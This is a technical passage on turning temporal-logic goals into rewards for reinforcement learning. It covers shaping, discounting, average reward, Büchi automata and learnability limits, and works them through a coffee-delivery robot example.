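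Starting the table at 0 is worse for the negated potential. The first wait earns 0.09, which raises its estimate above those of untried actions, so the agent tends to wait again. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that, in general, a first visit raises an estimate if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the initial value. They propose adding a constant to the non-terminal potentials to correct for the initial values, but warn that this can make all terminal states look too good or too bad early in training.

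### A time limit without correction

Now let the software stop every episode after ten steps and count no reward after that. An agent that waits without coffee the whole time earns

0.09 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.586

but breaking a decoration still earns 0.9. If the agent is too far away to deliver the coffee in time, both should be worth the same, but the shaped reward now favours breaking a decoration. An agent that fetches the coffee and then runs out of time does worst of all, with 0.9 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.551. With a paying sink instead of a terminal state after the delivery, the potentials before the delivery would be ten times as large, and so would these differences.

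The cause is the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N). Setting the potential of the cut-off state to zero, as Grześ recommends, raises the extra reward on the tenth step from 0.09 to 0.9. The first nine steps contribute about 0.551 and the tenth contributes 0.9⁹ × 0.9 ≈ 0.349. The total is 0.9, which restores the tie. That state keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

This correction is for learners that treat the cutoff as a terminal state. If the learner bootstraps at the cutoff, the potential should stay unchanged. Suppose the agent has no way to deliver the coffee, so every state without coffee has a shaped value of 0.9. The correct target at the cutoff is 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9. Setting the potential to zero while also bootstrapping would give 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.71, the same value as the best route through the corridor.

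Setting the final potential to zero also has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal earns a reward, every finite run that misses the goal then has the same return, however close it came. Its method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in exchange for faster learning.

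### Two different discount factors

The potentials cancel only if the learner and the shaping formula use the same γ. Suppose someone computes the shaping rewards with γ = 0.9, stores them on the machine's edges and later trains an agent with γ = 0.99. The agent still earns 0.1 for each step it holds the coffee, so holding it forever is now worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Delivering it earns 2 and ends the episode. Each step of delay raises the return, so the optimal agent fetches the coffee and never delivers it. For an agent one step from the office, this happens whenever the learner's γ is above 0.95.

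Because of the shaping, the agent keeps earning reward while the errand is unfinished. If someone stops it while it is holding the coffee, it loses 10, but in the original task it would lose at most 1.

The opposite mismatch causes a different failure, in which the agent breaks a decoration instead of making a delivery. If the stored rewards were computed for γ = 0.99 and the learner uses 0.9, breaking a decoration at the start earns 0.99, while a delivery ten moves away is worth only about 0.83.

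To prevent both failures, the software should compute γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) during training with the learner's own γ. The potentials can stay at −0.9 and −1. At γ = 0.99, waiting with coffee then earns 0.01 per step, and waiting forever earns a discounted total of 1, while delivering the coffee earns 2.

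## Choosing between discounted and average reward

Even when the shaping rewards are correct, discounting can make an agent prefer a policy that is less likely to complete its task. Suppose a robot carrying coffee has two ways into the office. It can jump over a gap, which delivers the coffee at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck forever. It can also keep trying a door that opens with probability 0.1 at each step. The delivery earns a single reward of 1.

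At γ = 0.9, the jump is worth 0.9. The door is worth

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.81² + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.526

because each further step multiplies the value by 0.9 for the discount and by 0.9 for the chance that the door is still shut. An optimal agent therefore jumps, and one time in ten it fails at a task that it could have completed every time. If the door opens with probability p per step, its value is p/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

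| Route | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Door, p = 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.917 | 0.991 | 1 |
| Door, p = 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.503 | 0.910 | 1 |
| Door, p = 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 1 |

The door has a higher value than the jump only if 1 − γ is smaller than p/(9(1 − p)). With p = 0.1, γ must be above about 0.988, so a discount factor of 0.99 is high enough, but it is too low for p = 0.01, where γ must be above about 0.9989. A sink that gives reward would scale both values equally, so it would not change these thresholds.

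The discounted value is the probability of success in a world that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the agent behaves as if each step carried a 10% risk of losing its chance to succeed. That may suit a task where delay matters, such as delivering coffee before it gets cold, but not the goal F office, whose value is the probability that the delivery ever happens.

### Why no discount factor works for every environment

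Alur and colleagues prove that raising γ cannot solve this problem in general. They call a translation from a goal to a reward "optimality preserving" if every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the goal, whatever the transition probabilities. The translation may use the environment's states, actions and labels but not those probabilities. For the goal of reaching a state labelled b, they describe a small environment in which no reward machine with discounted reward gives an optimality-preserving translation.

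The environment has a start, a goal, a waiting state and a dead end. From the start, action a₁ leads to the goal with probability p₁ and otherwise to the dead end. Action a₂ leads to the waiting state, where the agent remains with probability p₃ at each step and otherwise moves on to the goal. The designer has to choose the machine and γ before learning p₁ and p₃. The proof then finds probabilities that defeat the choice:

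1. Let p₁ = p₃ = 1. Now a₁ always reaches the goal and a₂ never does, so the machine must give a₁ a higher return, by some margin ε.
2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, all rewards from step t onward are worth at most γ^t/(1 − γ). Choose t so that this is no more than ε/2.
3. Lower p₃ to just below 1, so that the agent almost certainly waits for more than t steps. Reaching the goal after that can add at most ε/2 to the return of a₂, so a₁ still earns more.
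4. Lower p₁ as well, but by too little to use up the rest of a₁'s lead.

The optimal policy for the reward still takes action a₁, even though a₂ now reaches the goal with probability 1 and a₁ only with probability p₁. The proof also works for larger γ, but with a longer wait. With a margin of 1, step 2 requires t = 29 at γ = 0.9 and about t = 7,600 at γ = 0.999.

The argument does not depend on the machine having finitely many states, so it covers every discounted reward that depends on history. A small change extends it to safety goals. For any single environment, some γ below 1 is high enough, but finding it requires the probabilities, which the designer does not know.

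### A paying sink under average reward

With limit-average reward, Alur and colleagues do find an exact translation for reachability. Their two-state reward machine enters a sink state when the run reaches the goal and gives a reward of 1 on every step from then on. A run that reaches the goal has a long-run average of 1, however late it gets there, and any other run has an average of 0, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching the goal. The jump has an expected average of 0.9, and the door has an expected average of 1 for every p above 0.

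For a safety goal, the designer replaces each reward r with 1 − r. The agent then receives 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on, so its expected average reward is the probability that it never violates the condition.

This translation works only because the reward continues, since a single reward averages out to 0. A designer who wants an exact translation under average reward therefore has to accept a sink state that keeps giving reward, even though this gives the agent a reason to avoid being stopped.

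Average reward also gives the agent no reason to hurry. A one-off penalty of any size leaves the long-run average unchanged, so it doesn't discourage the agent from breaking a decoration.

A designer can restore a preference for speed by using bias to break ties between policies with the same average reward. A policy's bias is the total amount by which its rewards exceed or fall short of its long-run average. With p = 0.1, the agent at the door misses nine rewards on average before it gets through, so its bias is −9. With p = 0.01, its bias is −99. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average. It takes the faster of two routes that are certain to succeed, but never accepts a lower probability of success to save time.

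### Why not simply stop discounting?

There is another exact translation, which doesn't need a paying sink. If γ = 1 and the delivery earns 1 and ends the episode, the expected total reward is also the probability of delivery. The difficulty lies in learning from it. Suppose the agent is next to the office and can either deliver the coffee or wait. The Bellman equation for its value V is

V = max(V, 1)

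where the V on the right is the value of waiting. Every number from 1 upwards solves this equation. Even at the correct value of 1, waiting looks as good as delivering, because the agent can always deliver later. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way waits forever and earns nothing.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) reviews conditions under which Q-learning converges without discounting. At least one policy must be certain to terminate from every state, and every policy that isn't must have a total reward of minus infinity from at least one state. Waiting in the coffee task has a total reward of 0, so the task fails the second condition. A step penalty would fix this but could change the best policy. If each move has a penalty of c and a fall ends the episode, the door with p = 0.1 has an expected total reward of 1 − 10c and the jump 0.9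 − c. The agent therefore goes back to jumping when c is above about 0.011.

Average reward with a paying sink avoids the tie. Yu and Heidt give the optimality equations for average reward, which come in a pair:

g(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

Here g(s) is the best long-run average from s, and h(s) measures the advantage of starting in one state instead of another. The maximum in the second equation covers only the actions that achieve the maximum in the first. Next to the office, g is 1 after either waiting or delivering, so both actions achieve the first maximum. For waiting to achieve the second, 1 + h(s) would have to equal 0 + h(s), which is impossible. The equations therefore rule out waiting, because each step of it earns 1 less than the average.

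### "Infinitely often" and machines that see only labels

Average reward doesn't solve the problem for every goal. Consider GF b, which requires b to occur infinitely often, and a machine that gives 1 whenever b occurs. Suppose there are two actions. After the first, b occurs at every step with probability 0.9 and never occurs with probability 0.1. After the second, b is certain to occur at every tenth step. The first action has the higher expected average reward, 0.9 compared with 0.1, but it satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, while the second satisfies it with probability 1.

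A machine with more memory could keep giving the reward for ten steps after each b, which would raise the second action's average to 1. But if b came only every hundredth step, the average would be 0.1 again. Alur and colleagues prove that every machine has this weakness if it reads only labels and has to work in all environments.

The proof looks at cycles in the machine. A cycle on which b holds at every step must have a higher average reward than one on which b never holds, or the machine would fail in an environment that offers a choice between the two. The machine has finitely many such cycles, so there is a smallest gap ε between the average rewards of the two kinds. The proof then considers a part of the machine that it can't leave once inside. This part contains a cycle without b, and from a state on that cycle the machine can also read one b and eventually return.

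An environment can therefore send the machine around the b-free cycle m times, then through the detour with b, and repeat this forever. This satisfies the formula, but as m grows, the average reward falls towards that of the b-free cycle or lower. For a large enough m, the agent earns more from an action that has a probability slightly below 1 of producing b at every step forever and otherwise leads to a dead end.

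Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could do better.

### Machines that read the environment's transitions

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can. The paper's translation covers all ω-regular goals, the requirements on infinite runs that finite automata can express. These include every LTL formula.

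An example shows why the machine needs memory. A car must visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step on the road, it can drive on or turn into the station, and after a visit it returns to the road. Every successful run ends with the car driving on forever, so under a Markovian reward its long-run average is the reward for driving on. A car that never visits the station gets the same average, so the reward can't separate success from failure, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. A machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, can separate them by giving a reward of 1 per step only in the one-visit state.

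For the general translation, Le and colleagues first assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. They combine the environment with an automaton for the goal and look for end components. An end component is a set of product states, with some allowed actions in each, where the agent can stay forever and reach any state from any other. With probability 1, a run eventually stays in one end component and takes each of its actions infinitely often. The run satisfies the goal if that component meets the automaton's acceptance condition.

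Rewarding the agent whenever it is in an accepting component does not guarantee that it achieves the goal. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is to visit state s₁ infinitely often, and from s₀ the agent can either stay or go to s₁ and back. The two states together form an accepting component, so an agent that stayed in s₀ forever would receive full reward without ever visiting s₁.

Le and colleagues therefore use accepting components with exactly one allowed action in each state. An agent that follows these actions has to visit the whole component again and again. The machine gives 1 per step while the agent complies and moves to a silent sink if it deviates. They prove two facts about this machine:

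- No policy has an average reward higher than its probability of satisfying the goal.
- For every policy, some policy has an average reward at least as high as the first one's probability of satisfying the goal.

The highest average therefore equals the highest probability, and any policy that achieves the highest average also achieves the highest probability. Similarly, a policy within 0.01 of the highest average is within 0.01 of the highest probability.

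This doesn't contradict the result about labels, because the new machine takes the environment's transitions as input and is designed for a given set of states and actions. If b occurs only once in a cycle of a hundred steps, the machine can still give a reward at every step, because it detects that the cycle leads to b.

The construction keeps restricting the agent's actions even after it has achieved a goal that needs achieving only once. After the coffee delivery, F office is true whatever the agent does, but the machine still prescribes one action in each state. If that action is walking into the office's end wall, an agent that steps into the corridor instead loses all later reward. The two-state machine of Alur and colleagues has no such requirement, so it is the better choice for simple reachability.

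If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also has to record every transition the agent has seen. It computes the components from this record, and discovering a new transition cancels an earlier deviation. Mistakes made while exploring don't affect the long-run average, because it ignores any finite stretch. With known transitions, the machine is about as large as the automaton, but keeping the record can make it far larger. In the three-cell corridor, nine pairs, two actions and three possible next cells give 54 possible transitions, and so 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, different records.

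### Learning when some moves cannot be undone

An exact translation of a temporal goal into rewards is useful only if an algorithm can learn from those rewards. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) argue for learning from average reward directly in tasks that never end. With discounting, the discount factor γ has to be close to 1, which makes learning slow and often unstable. How close it has to be depends on the environment, which is unknown.

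One such algorithm, differential Q-learning, keeps an estimate r̄ of the best average reward next to its table of Q-values. After each step it computes the error

r − r̄ + max_{a′} q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

and moves both q(s, a) and r̄ in the direction of this error. Its convergence proof requires a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from every state to every other. Products with sinks violate this requirement. After a successful jump the best average is 1, and after a fall it is 0, so no single r̄ is correct for both.

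Kazemi and colleagues consider only goals that no finite beginning of a run can spoil, such as GF b. For these goals, they build reward machines that keep the product communicating if the environment is communicating. In their experiments, the agent learned optimal policies in one unbroken run, including on tasks where earlier methods failed because the product was not communicating. Their approach does not cover the jump, however, because a robot that falls can never get back, so the environment is not communicating.

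Yu and Heidt handle irreversible moves with an algorithm that divides the states into regions within which the agent can move freely, and states that it only passes through. The algorithm learns the best average reward for each region separately. A second learner then decides whether the agent should stay in a region or leave it, and by which exit. In the coffee example, the region after a delivery is worth 1 and the region after a fall is worth 0, so the second learner compares 0.9 for the jump with 1 for the door. The algorithm doesn't require the transition probabilities, only information about which transitions are possible.

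### What "learned in the limit" promises

Le and colleagues' method needs no such knowledge. It solves a series of discounted problems with γ rising towards 1. In round k, a standard algorithm looks for a policy within 1/k of the optimum for γ = 1 − 1/k, and fails with probability at most 1/k². The sum of these bounds is finite (about 1.64), so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. As γ approaches 1, a policy's discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approaches its average reward. There are finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so from some round on, every successful round returns one with the best possible average reward.

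Together with the translation for ω-regular goals, this shows that an algorithm can learn all LTL goals in the limit, which answers another question that Alur and colleagues left open. With probability 1, there is a round after which every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

The theorem doesn't say when that round comes. For the jump and the door, it depends on p:

| Chance that the door opens per step | First round in which γ is high enough |
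|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82 |
| 0.01 | 892 |
| 0.001 | 8,992 |

Until then, a successful round produces a policy that takes the jump. An agent that doesn't know p can't tell whether it has passed the critical round, and the algorithm's output doesn't show it.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, criticise this approach for giving no insight into when optimal policies appear, and note that it has no implementation. Their algorithm learns reachability without converting it to rewards. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^k, and simulates the environment often enough to find a policy within 1/2^k of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2^k. Once the assumption is correct and 1/2^k is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, every successful stage returns an optimal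 policy.

For the door with p = 0.001, the gap is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which takes four stages, and the guess becomes correct at stage 10. Ten stages is far fewer than 8,992 rounds, but later stages need many more simulations, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. In tests on standard benchmarks, the algorithm found optimal policies quickly. The critical stage still depends on quantities the learner doesn't know, so this algorithm can't report when it has succeeded either.

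### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

A stronger guarantee would set in advance how many samples are enough. An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, after that many samples, its policy's value is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The number may depend on ε, δ and the size of the problem, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward.

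Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of every run determine whether the formula is true. "Coffee within 100 steps" meets this condition, but F office, G ¬decoration and GF mail do not.

They explain the result with two environments that look almost the same. In both, the agent starts in state g, wants to reach h and has two actions. In the first environment, a₁ leads to h with probability p and a₂ leads to a dead end with probability p. In the second, the actions are swapped. Otherwise the agent stays in g. Until it has seen at least one exit from g, it can only guess which action is correct. A PAC algorithm therefore needs at least

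log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Whatever number an algorithm names in advance, a small enough p makes it too low.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on this example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

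Discounted reward avoids the problem because the hard cases barely affect the discounted value. If p is one in a million and γ = 0.9, a single reward of 1 for reaching h has an expected discounted value of only about 0.00001, even for an agent that knows the correct action. Both actions are then within 0.01 of the optimum, so a PAC algorithm with that tolerance may return either, although one action satisfies the goal F h with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.

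Alur and colleagues attribute this difference to what they call robustness. A goal is robust if a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is also nearly optimal in the real environment. Discounted reward has this property, but reachability, safety and limit-average reward do not. For example, if the door opens once in a million steps in the model but is jammed in reality, the policy that is best in the model never delivers the real coffee.

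They use similar reasoning to prove that safety goals have no PAC algorithm. Suppose such an algorithm existed and could return at most N bad policies. It runs in an environment where two actions both look perfectly safe. Two variants of this environment each attach a tiny risk to a different action, so that no policy is nearly optimal in both. If the risk is small enough, the first 2N + 1 samples from either variant will probably contain no accidents and look just like samples from the original. In the original environment, the algorithm would therefore have to return mostly policies that are good for the first variant with probability at least 0.8, and mostly policies that are good for the second with at least the same probability. This is impossible, because the two outcomes are mutually exclusive and their probabilities would add up to at least 1.6. Alur and colleagues extend the result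 to reachability and to limit-average reward, so an exact translation into average reward can't provide a PAC guarantee.

Designers can get one by weakening the goal with a deadline or by supplying a fact about the environment, such as a lower limit on its non-zero transition probabilities. The door with p = 0.1 succeeds within 10 steps with probability 0.65 and within 22 steps with probability 0.90, so it beats the jump if the deadline is at least 22 steps. With a deadline, the designer states explicitly how long a delivery may take instead of leaving it to γ. If the designer instead supplies a lower limit of 0.001 for the door and the jump, an algorithm could work out how long it must keep testing the door before it can treat it as jammed.

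Many published methods instead replace the formula with a reward that has an adjustable parameter. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that the policies from these methods become optimal for the original formula only as the parameter approaches a limit it can never reach. The discount factor in the coffee example is such a parameter. If the door opens once in a hundred steps, the best policy for γ = 0.99 is to jump, so an agent can learn that policy with a PAC guarantee and still not have an optimal policy for the formula.

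## Rewarding goals that must be met again and again

An agent that must keep delivering mail never finishes, so its reward has to continue. A simple reward machine gives 1 for each delivery and then returns to its first state. This rewards the agent for delivering often, while the goal only requires that deliveries never stop. An optimal agent may therefore deliver faster even if that raises its risk of failing altogether.

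### Büchi automata and accepting end components

A Büchi automaton reads an infinite sequence of labels and accepts it if some accepting transition occurs infinitely often. This requirement is called the Büchi condition.

Suppose the mail is in cell 0 of the three-cell corridor and the office is in cell 2. The automaton for repeated deliveries has two states, "no mail" and "mail". It moves to "mail" when the agent reaches cell 0 and back to "no mail" when the agent reaches the office, and only the move back is accepting.

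A run of the product MDP eventually stays in a kind of region called an end component. An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition. In the corridor, walking back and forth between the mail and the office forms a component of four product states, which is accepting because it includes the delivery. Walking into the end wall while in the office without mail forms a component of one state, which is not accepting.

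Inside an accepting component, the agent can repeat every allowed action forever. The highest probability of satisfying the goal therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting component and staying there, a rule used in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018).

For some goals, a Büchi automaton must be nondeterministic, meaning that it can guess. FG office requires the agent to reach the office at some point and never leave again. No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy this formula. If one existed, it would have to take an accepting transition after enough {office} labels in a row, because the agent might stay there forever. One could then feed it a single empty label, followed by {office} labels until the next accepting transition, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept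 this sequence even though the agent keeps leaving the office.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton solves this problem by letting the agent choose when to jump from one automaton state to another. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example with three states. The automaton stays in state 0 until the agent chooses to jump to state 1, which takes no step in the environment. State 1 is accepting, and the automaton stays there as long as the agent stays in the required place. If the agent leaves, the automaton moves to state 2, a dead end. The agent therefore fails if it jumps too early, but not if it jumps late.

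In the product, the jump is an extra action. Automata of this kind can express every ω-regular goal. With a suitable one, the best policy in the product is also the best in the original environment.

### Why a reward for each success fails

Voloshin and colleagues describe an agent with two options. The safe option always leads to an accepting state, to which the agent then returns every two steps. The fast option leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. If each visit earns 1, the discounted returns, counted from the first visit, are

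safe: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

fast: α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.8, the safe option is worth 5.26 and the fast option is worth 8. An optimal agent takes the fast option and fails one time in five, although it could have succeeded every time.

The fast option has the higher return if α/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ²). Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), this simplifies to

α > 1/(1 + γ)

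The threshold is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and 0.503 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. Voloshin and colleagues incorrectly give it as 1/2 for every γ.

For α = 0.8, a discount factor below 0.25 would make the safe option better. But an agent that impatient would choose wrongly in the earlier example of jumping a gap or trying a door that opens one time in ten, where γ had to be above 0.988. If one environment offered both choices, no discount factor would lead the agent to choose correctly in both. Limit-average reward doesn't help either, because the safe option averages 0.5 and the fast option 0.8.

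Adding penalties can cause a different failure. Sadigh and colleagues (2014) derived rewards from a Rabin automaton, which accepts a run that satisfies at least one of several pairs of conditions. Each pair requires some transitions to occur infinitely often and others to eventually stop. The learner picks one pair and receives rewards for the first kind of transition and penalties for the second.

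Hahn and colleagues use a grid of four cells to show the problem. The agent starts in one corner and must settle forever in either neighbouring cell without ever entering the opposite corner. The action "rest" keeps it in place, and "go" moves it to one of the two cells next to it, say with probability 1/2 each. Going once and then resting always succeeds. But each Rabin pair covers only one of the two safe cells, so an agent rewarded for that pair has to move again if it lands in the other cell. That move takes it to the forbidden corner half the time and back to the start otherwise. Its probability x of reaching the rewarded cell therefore satisfies x = 1/2 + 1/4 x, which gives x = 2/3. Rewarding either pair thus fails to lead the agent to the policy that always succeeds.

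### Sending successes to a rewarded sink

Hahn and colleagues instead add a new state, the target, which the agent never leaves and where it earns a reward of 1 at every step. Each accepting transition leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as usual. The agent earns no other rewards, so the limit-average reward equals the probability of reaching the target. The target exists only in the training software, which draws a random number at each accepting transition to determine whether the agent moves there.

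Each accepting transition works like a lottery ticket. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions wins with probability 1, however far apart they are. The safe option is therefore correctly valued at 1 and the fast option at 0.8.

A failing run can also win, if it takes some accepting transitions before it fails. With k of them, it reaches the target with probability 1 − ζ^k. The main theorem of Hahn and colleagues shows that this does no harm if ζ is high enough. For every finite environment there is a threshold below 1, and for any ζ above it, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the target also maximises the probability of satisfying the goal. The proof compares the two probabilities:

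1. It is enough to consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current product state. There are finitely many of them, and at least one is optimal.
2. Let a be a policy's probability of satisfying the goal and p its probability of reaching the target. Every satisfying run reaches the target with probability 1, so p is at least a.
3. Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in its final component. Since 1 − ζ^k is at most k(1 − ζ), failing runs can raise p by at most (1 − ζ)f. So a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.
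4. Let δ be the gap in a between the best policies and the next best. If (1 − ζ)f is smaller than δ for every policy, no worse policy can overtake the best ones.

For example, if δ = 0.2 and f is never above 10, any ζ above 0.98 works. The designer usually doesn't know δ or the bound on f, just as they usually don't know the critical value of γ. But if some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works, because a policy that can fail always has some chance of failing before it reaches the target.

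An experiment called "deferred" tests this last case. The agent makes a single choice between two chains of states. Action a leads to a chain with accepting transitions throughout, but the chain ends in a component that has none, so this action never satisfies the goal. Action b leads to a chain without accepting transitions that ends in an accepting component, so it always satisfies the goal.

Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ and averaged five runs. At low values, the algorithm rated both actions equally good, so their software chose between them at random and the resulting policy satisfied the goal with probability 0.5. As ζ increased, this probability jumped abruptly to 1. The learned value of action a kept falling and reached its true satisfaction probability of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

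The theorem holds at every ζ here, but the difference between actions a and b can be too small for a learner to detect. If the chain has 20 accepting transitions, action a reaches the target with probability 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5, 0.88 at ζ = 0.9 and 0.18 at ζ = 0.99. Action b reaches it with probability 1 in each case.

A high ζ also delays the reward. At ζ = 0.99, the agent needs 100 accepting transitions on average to reach the target, which requires long episodes. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition and ends the run with probability 1 − ζ each time. The expected total is the old probability of reaching the target divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies stays the same. At ζ = 0.9, the safe option is worth 10 and the fast option 8.

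The random ending isn't necessary either. A run reaches its second reward with probability ζ, its third with probability ζ², and so on, so the software can let the run continue and multiply the rewards by these factors. This is the same as discounting only when the agent earns a reward.

### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues use the same rule under the name eventual discounting. The value of a policy is

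V = E[ Σ_i Γ_i · 1(b_i is accepting) ]

where b_i is the automaton state at step i and Γ_i is γ to the power of the number of earlier accepting visits. Steps between visits cost nothing. At γ = 0.9, the safe option earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the fast option earns 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Every satisfying run earns exactly 1/(1 − γ), and a failing run with k accepting visits earns (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). Only these visits on failing runs can make the value misleading. Let O_π be their expected number for a policy π, given that the run fails. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest value falls short of the best possible satisfaction probability by at most

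2 log(1/γ) · sup_π O_π

where the supremum (sup) is the least upper bound over all policies. In the example, failing runs never reach an accepting state, so the bound is 0 and any γ works.

If the safe option is unavailable, the agent must choose between the fast option and one that gives exactly 20 accepting visits and then fails. At γ = 0.9, the 20 visits are worth 8.78, so the agent prefers certain failure to an 80% chance of success. At γ = 0.99, the 20 visits are worth 18.2 and the fast option is worth 80. The agent's preference switches at γ ≈ 0.923. With O_π = 20, the general bound is 4.2 at γ = 0.9, which is useless because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. At γ = 0.999, the bound is 0.04.

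The supremum is finite in a finite environment with deterministic policies, but it may be infinite when there are infinitely many policies, because some policies can succeed any number of times before they fail. Voloshin and colleagues note that observers could not tell such a policy from an optimal one in any realistic amount of time.

Steps without discounting also complicate learning. In a dead end, the reward is 0 and the next state's value is not discounted, so the Bellman equation is V = V, and every number solves it. If a Q-table starts at 10, the dead end keeps that value forever. The fast option then looks worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10, the same as the safe one. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, 2024) proves that the solution is unique if the value is 0 in every component that has no accepting states and no way out. Starting the table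 at 0 meets this condition for the dead end.

A discount also normally makes errors shrink at each update. A 2024 follow-up, *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, addresses the loss of this property for a fixed policy. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds a counter to the product state and proves that, with suitable reward limits and discount factor, the policy with the highest return again has the highest probability of meeting the Büchi condition.

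Eventual discounting gives the agent no reason to hurry. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL* that every policy that eventually reaches a goal gets the same return, however many steps it takes. They discount every step instead, accepting that the agent may be slightly less likely to satisfy the formula. The loss can be larger with this objective, which favours the fast option of the two above and so lowers the probability of satisfying the formula from 1 to 0.8.

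### Average reward without restarting the environment

The experiments above divide training into episodes, so an agent that fails can start again. Kazemi and colleagues train agents in a single unbroken run and return to the simple reward of 1 per accepting transition. They restrict the goals and environments so that making accepting transitions frequently cannot conflict with meeting the goal with certainty.

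The goals must be *absolute liveness* properties. A run that satisfies such a goal still satisfies it after any finite prefix is added. In LTL, this means that φ is satisfiable and equivalent to F φ. F office, FG office and GF office all qualify. G ¬decoration does not, because a prefix in which the agent breaks a decoration violates it. The designer can use FG ¬decoration instead, but this only requires the agent to eventually stop breaking decorations.

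The environment must also be communicating, which rules out the fast option's dead end. The agent can then always reach an accepting component if one exists, whatever mistakes it made earlier. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the goal is therefore either 0 or 1.

Even if the environment is communicating, the product may not be, because the automaton can still trap the agent. For example, the goal (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a) requires the agent to eventually stay in states labelled a or in states without that label. The automaton has a separate accepting state for each choice, and after entering one, it can't move to the other.

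Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the machine to its first state without moving the agent in the environment. To get from one product state to another, the agent can return to its starting position, reset the machine and continue from there. A finite number of resets doesn't affect whether a run meets the goal, because that doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the run.

Each reset gives a negative reward c, which must be large enough in magnitude to discourage endless resetting. If every policy that keeps resetting does so on at least a fraction p_min of its steps, a penalty larger than 1/p_min makes the average reward of any such policy negative. For example, if these policies reset at least once every 50 steps, any c below −50 is enough. The designer can also save training time by adding automatic resets from machine states that can no longer lead to an accepting transition.

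The guarantee covers only policies that depend on the current product state. For FG a, an agent with unlimited memory could see a for one step, leave and reset, then see it for two steps, leave and reset, and so on. Its resets become so rare that its average reward is still 1, but it never stops leaving a, so it fails the goal. An agent that stays in a has the same average reward and satisfies the goal.

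The method also works if the environment has some states that the agent only passes through on its way to a communicating part. A run that satisfies the goal must then still satisfy it when a finite beginning is removed, as well as when one is added. GF office meets this condition. F office doesn't, because the agent might pass the office once and never be able to return.

In their main test, Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with the ζ-sink and with the method of Bozkurt and colleagues, without restarting the environment. They sampled 200 combinations of settings for each method on each task and trained for 10 million steps. On many tasks, no combination worked for either earlier method. For the average-reward method, at least one combination on every task satisfied the goal with probability 1. Because the earlier methods were designed for episodes, the researchers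 also tuned all three methods by hand and let the earlier two restart. The table gives training times in seconds for five of the ten tasks.

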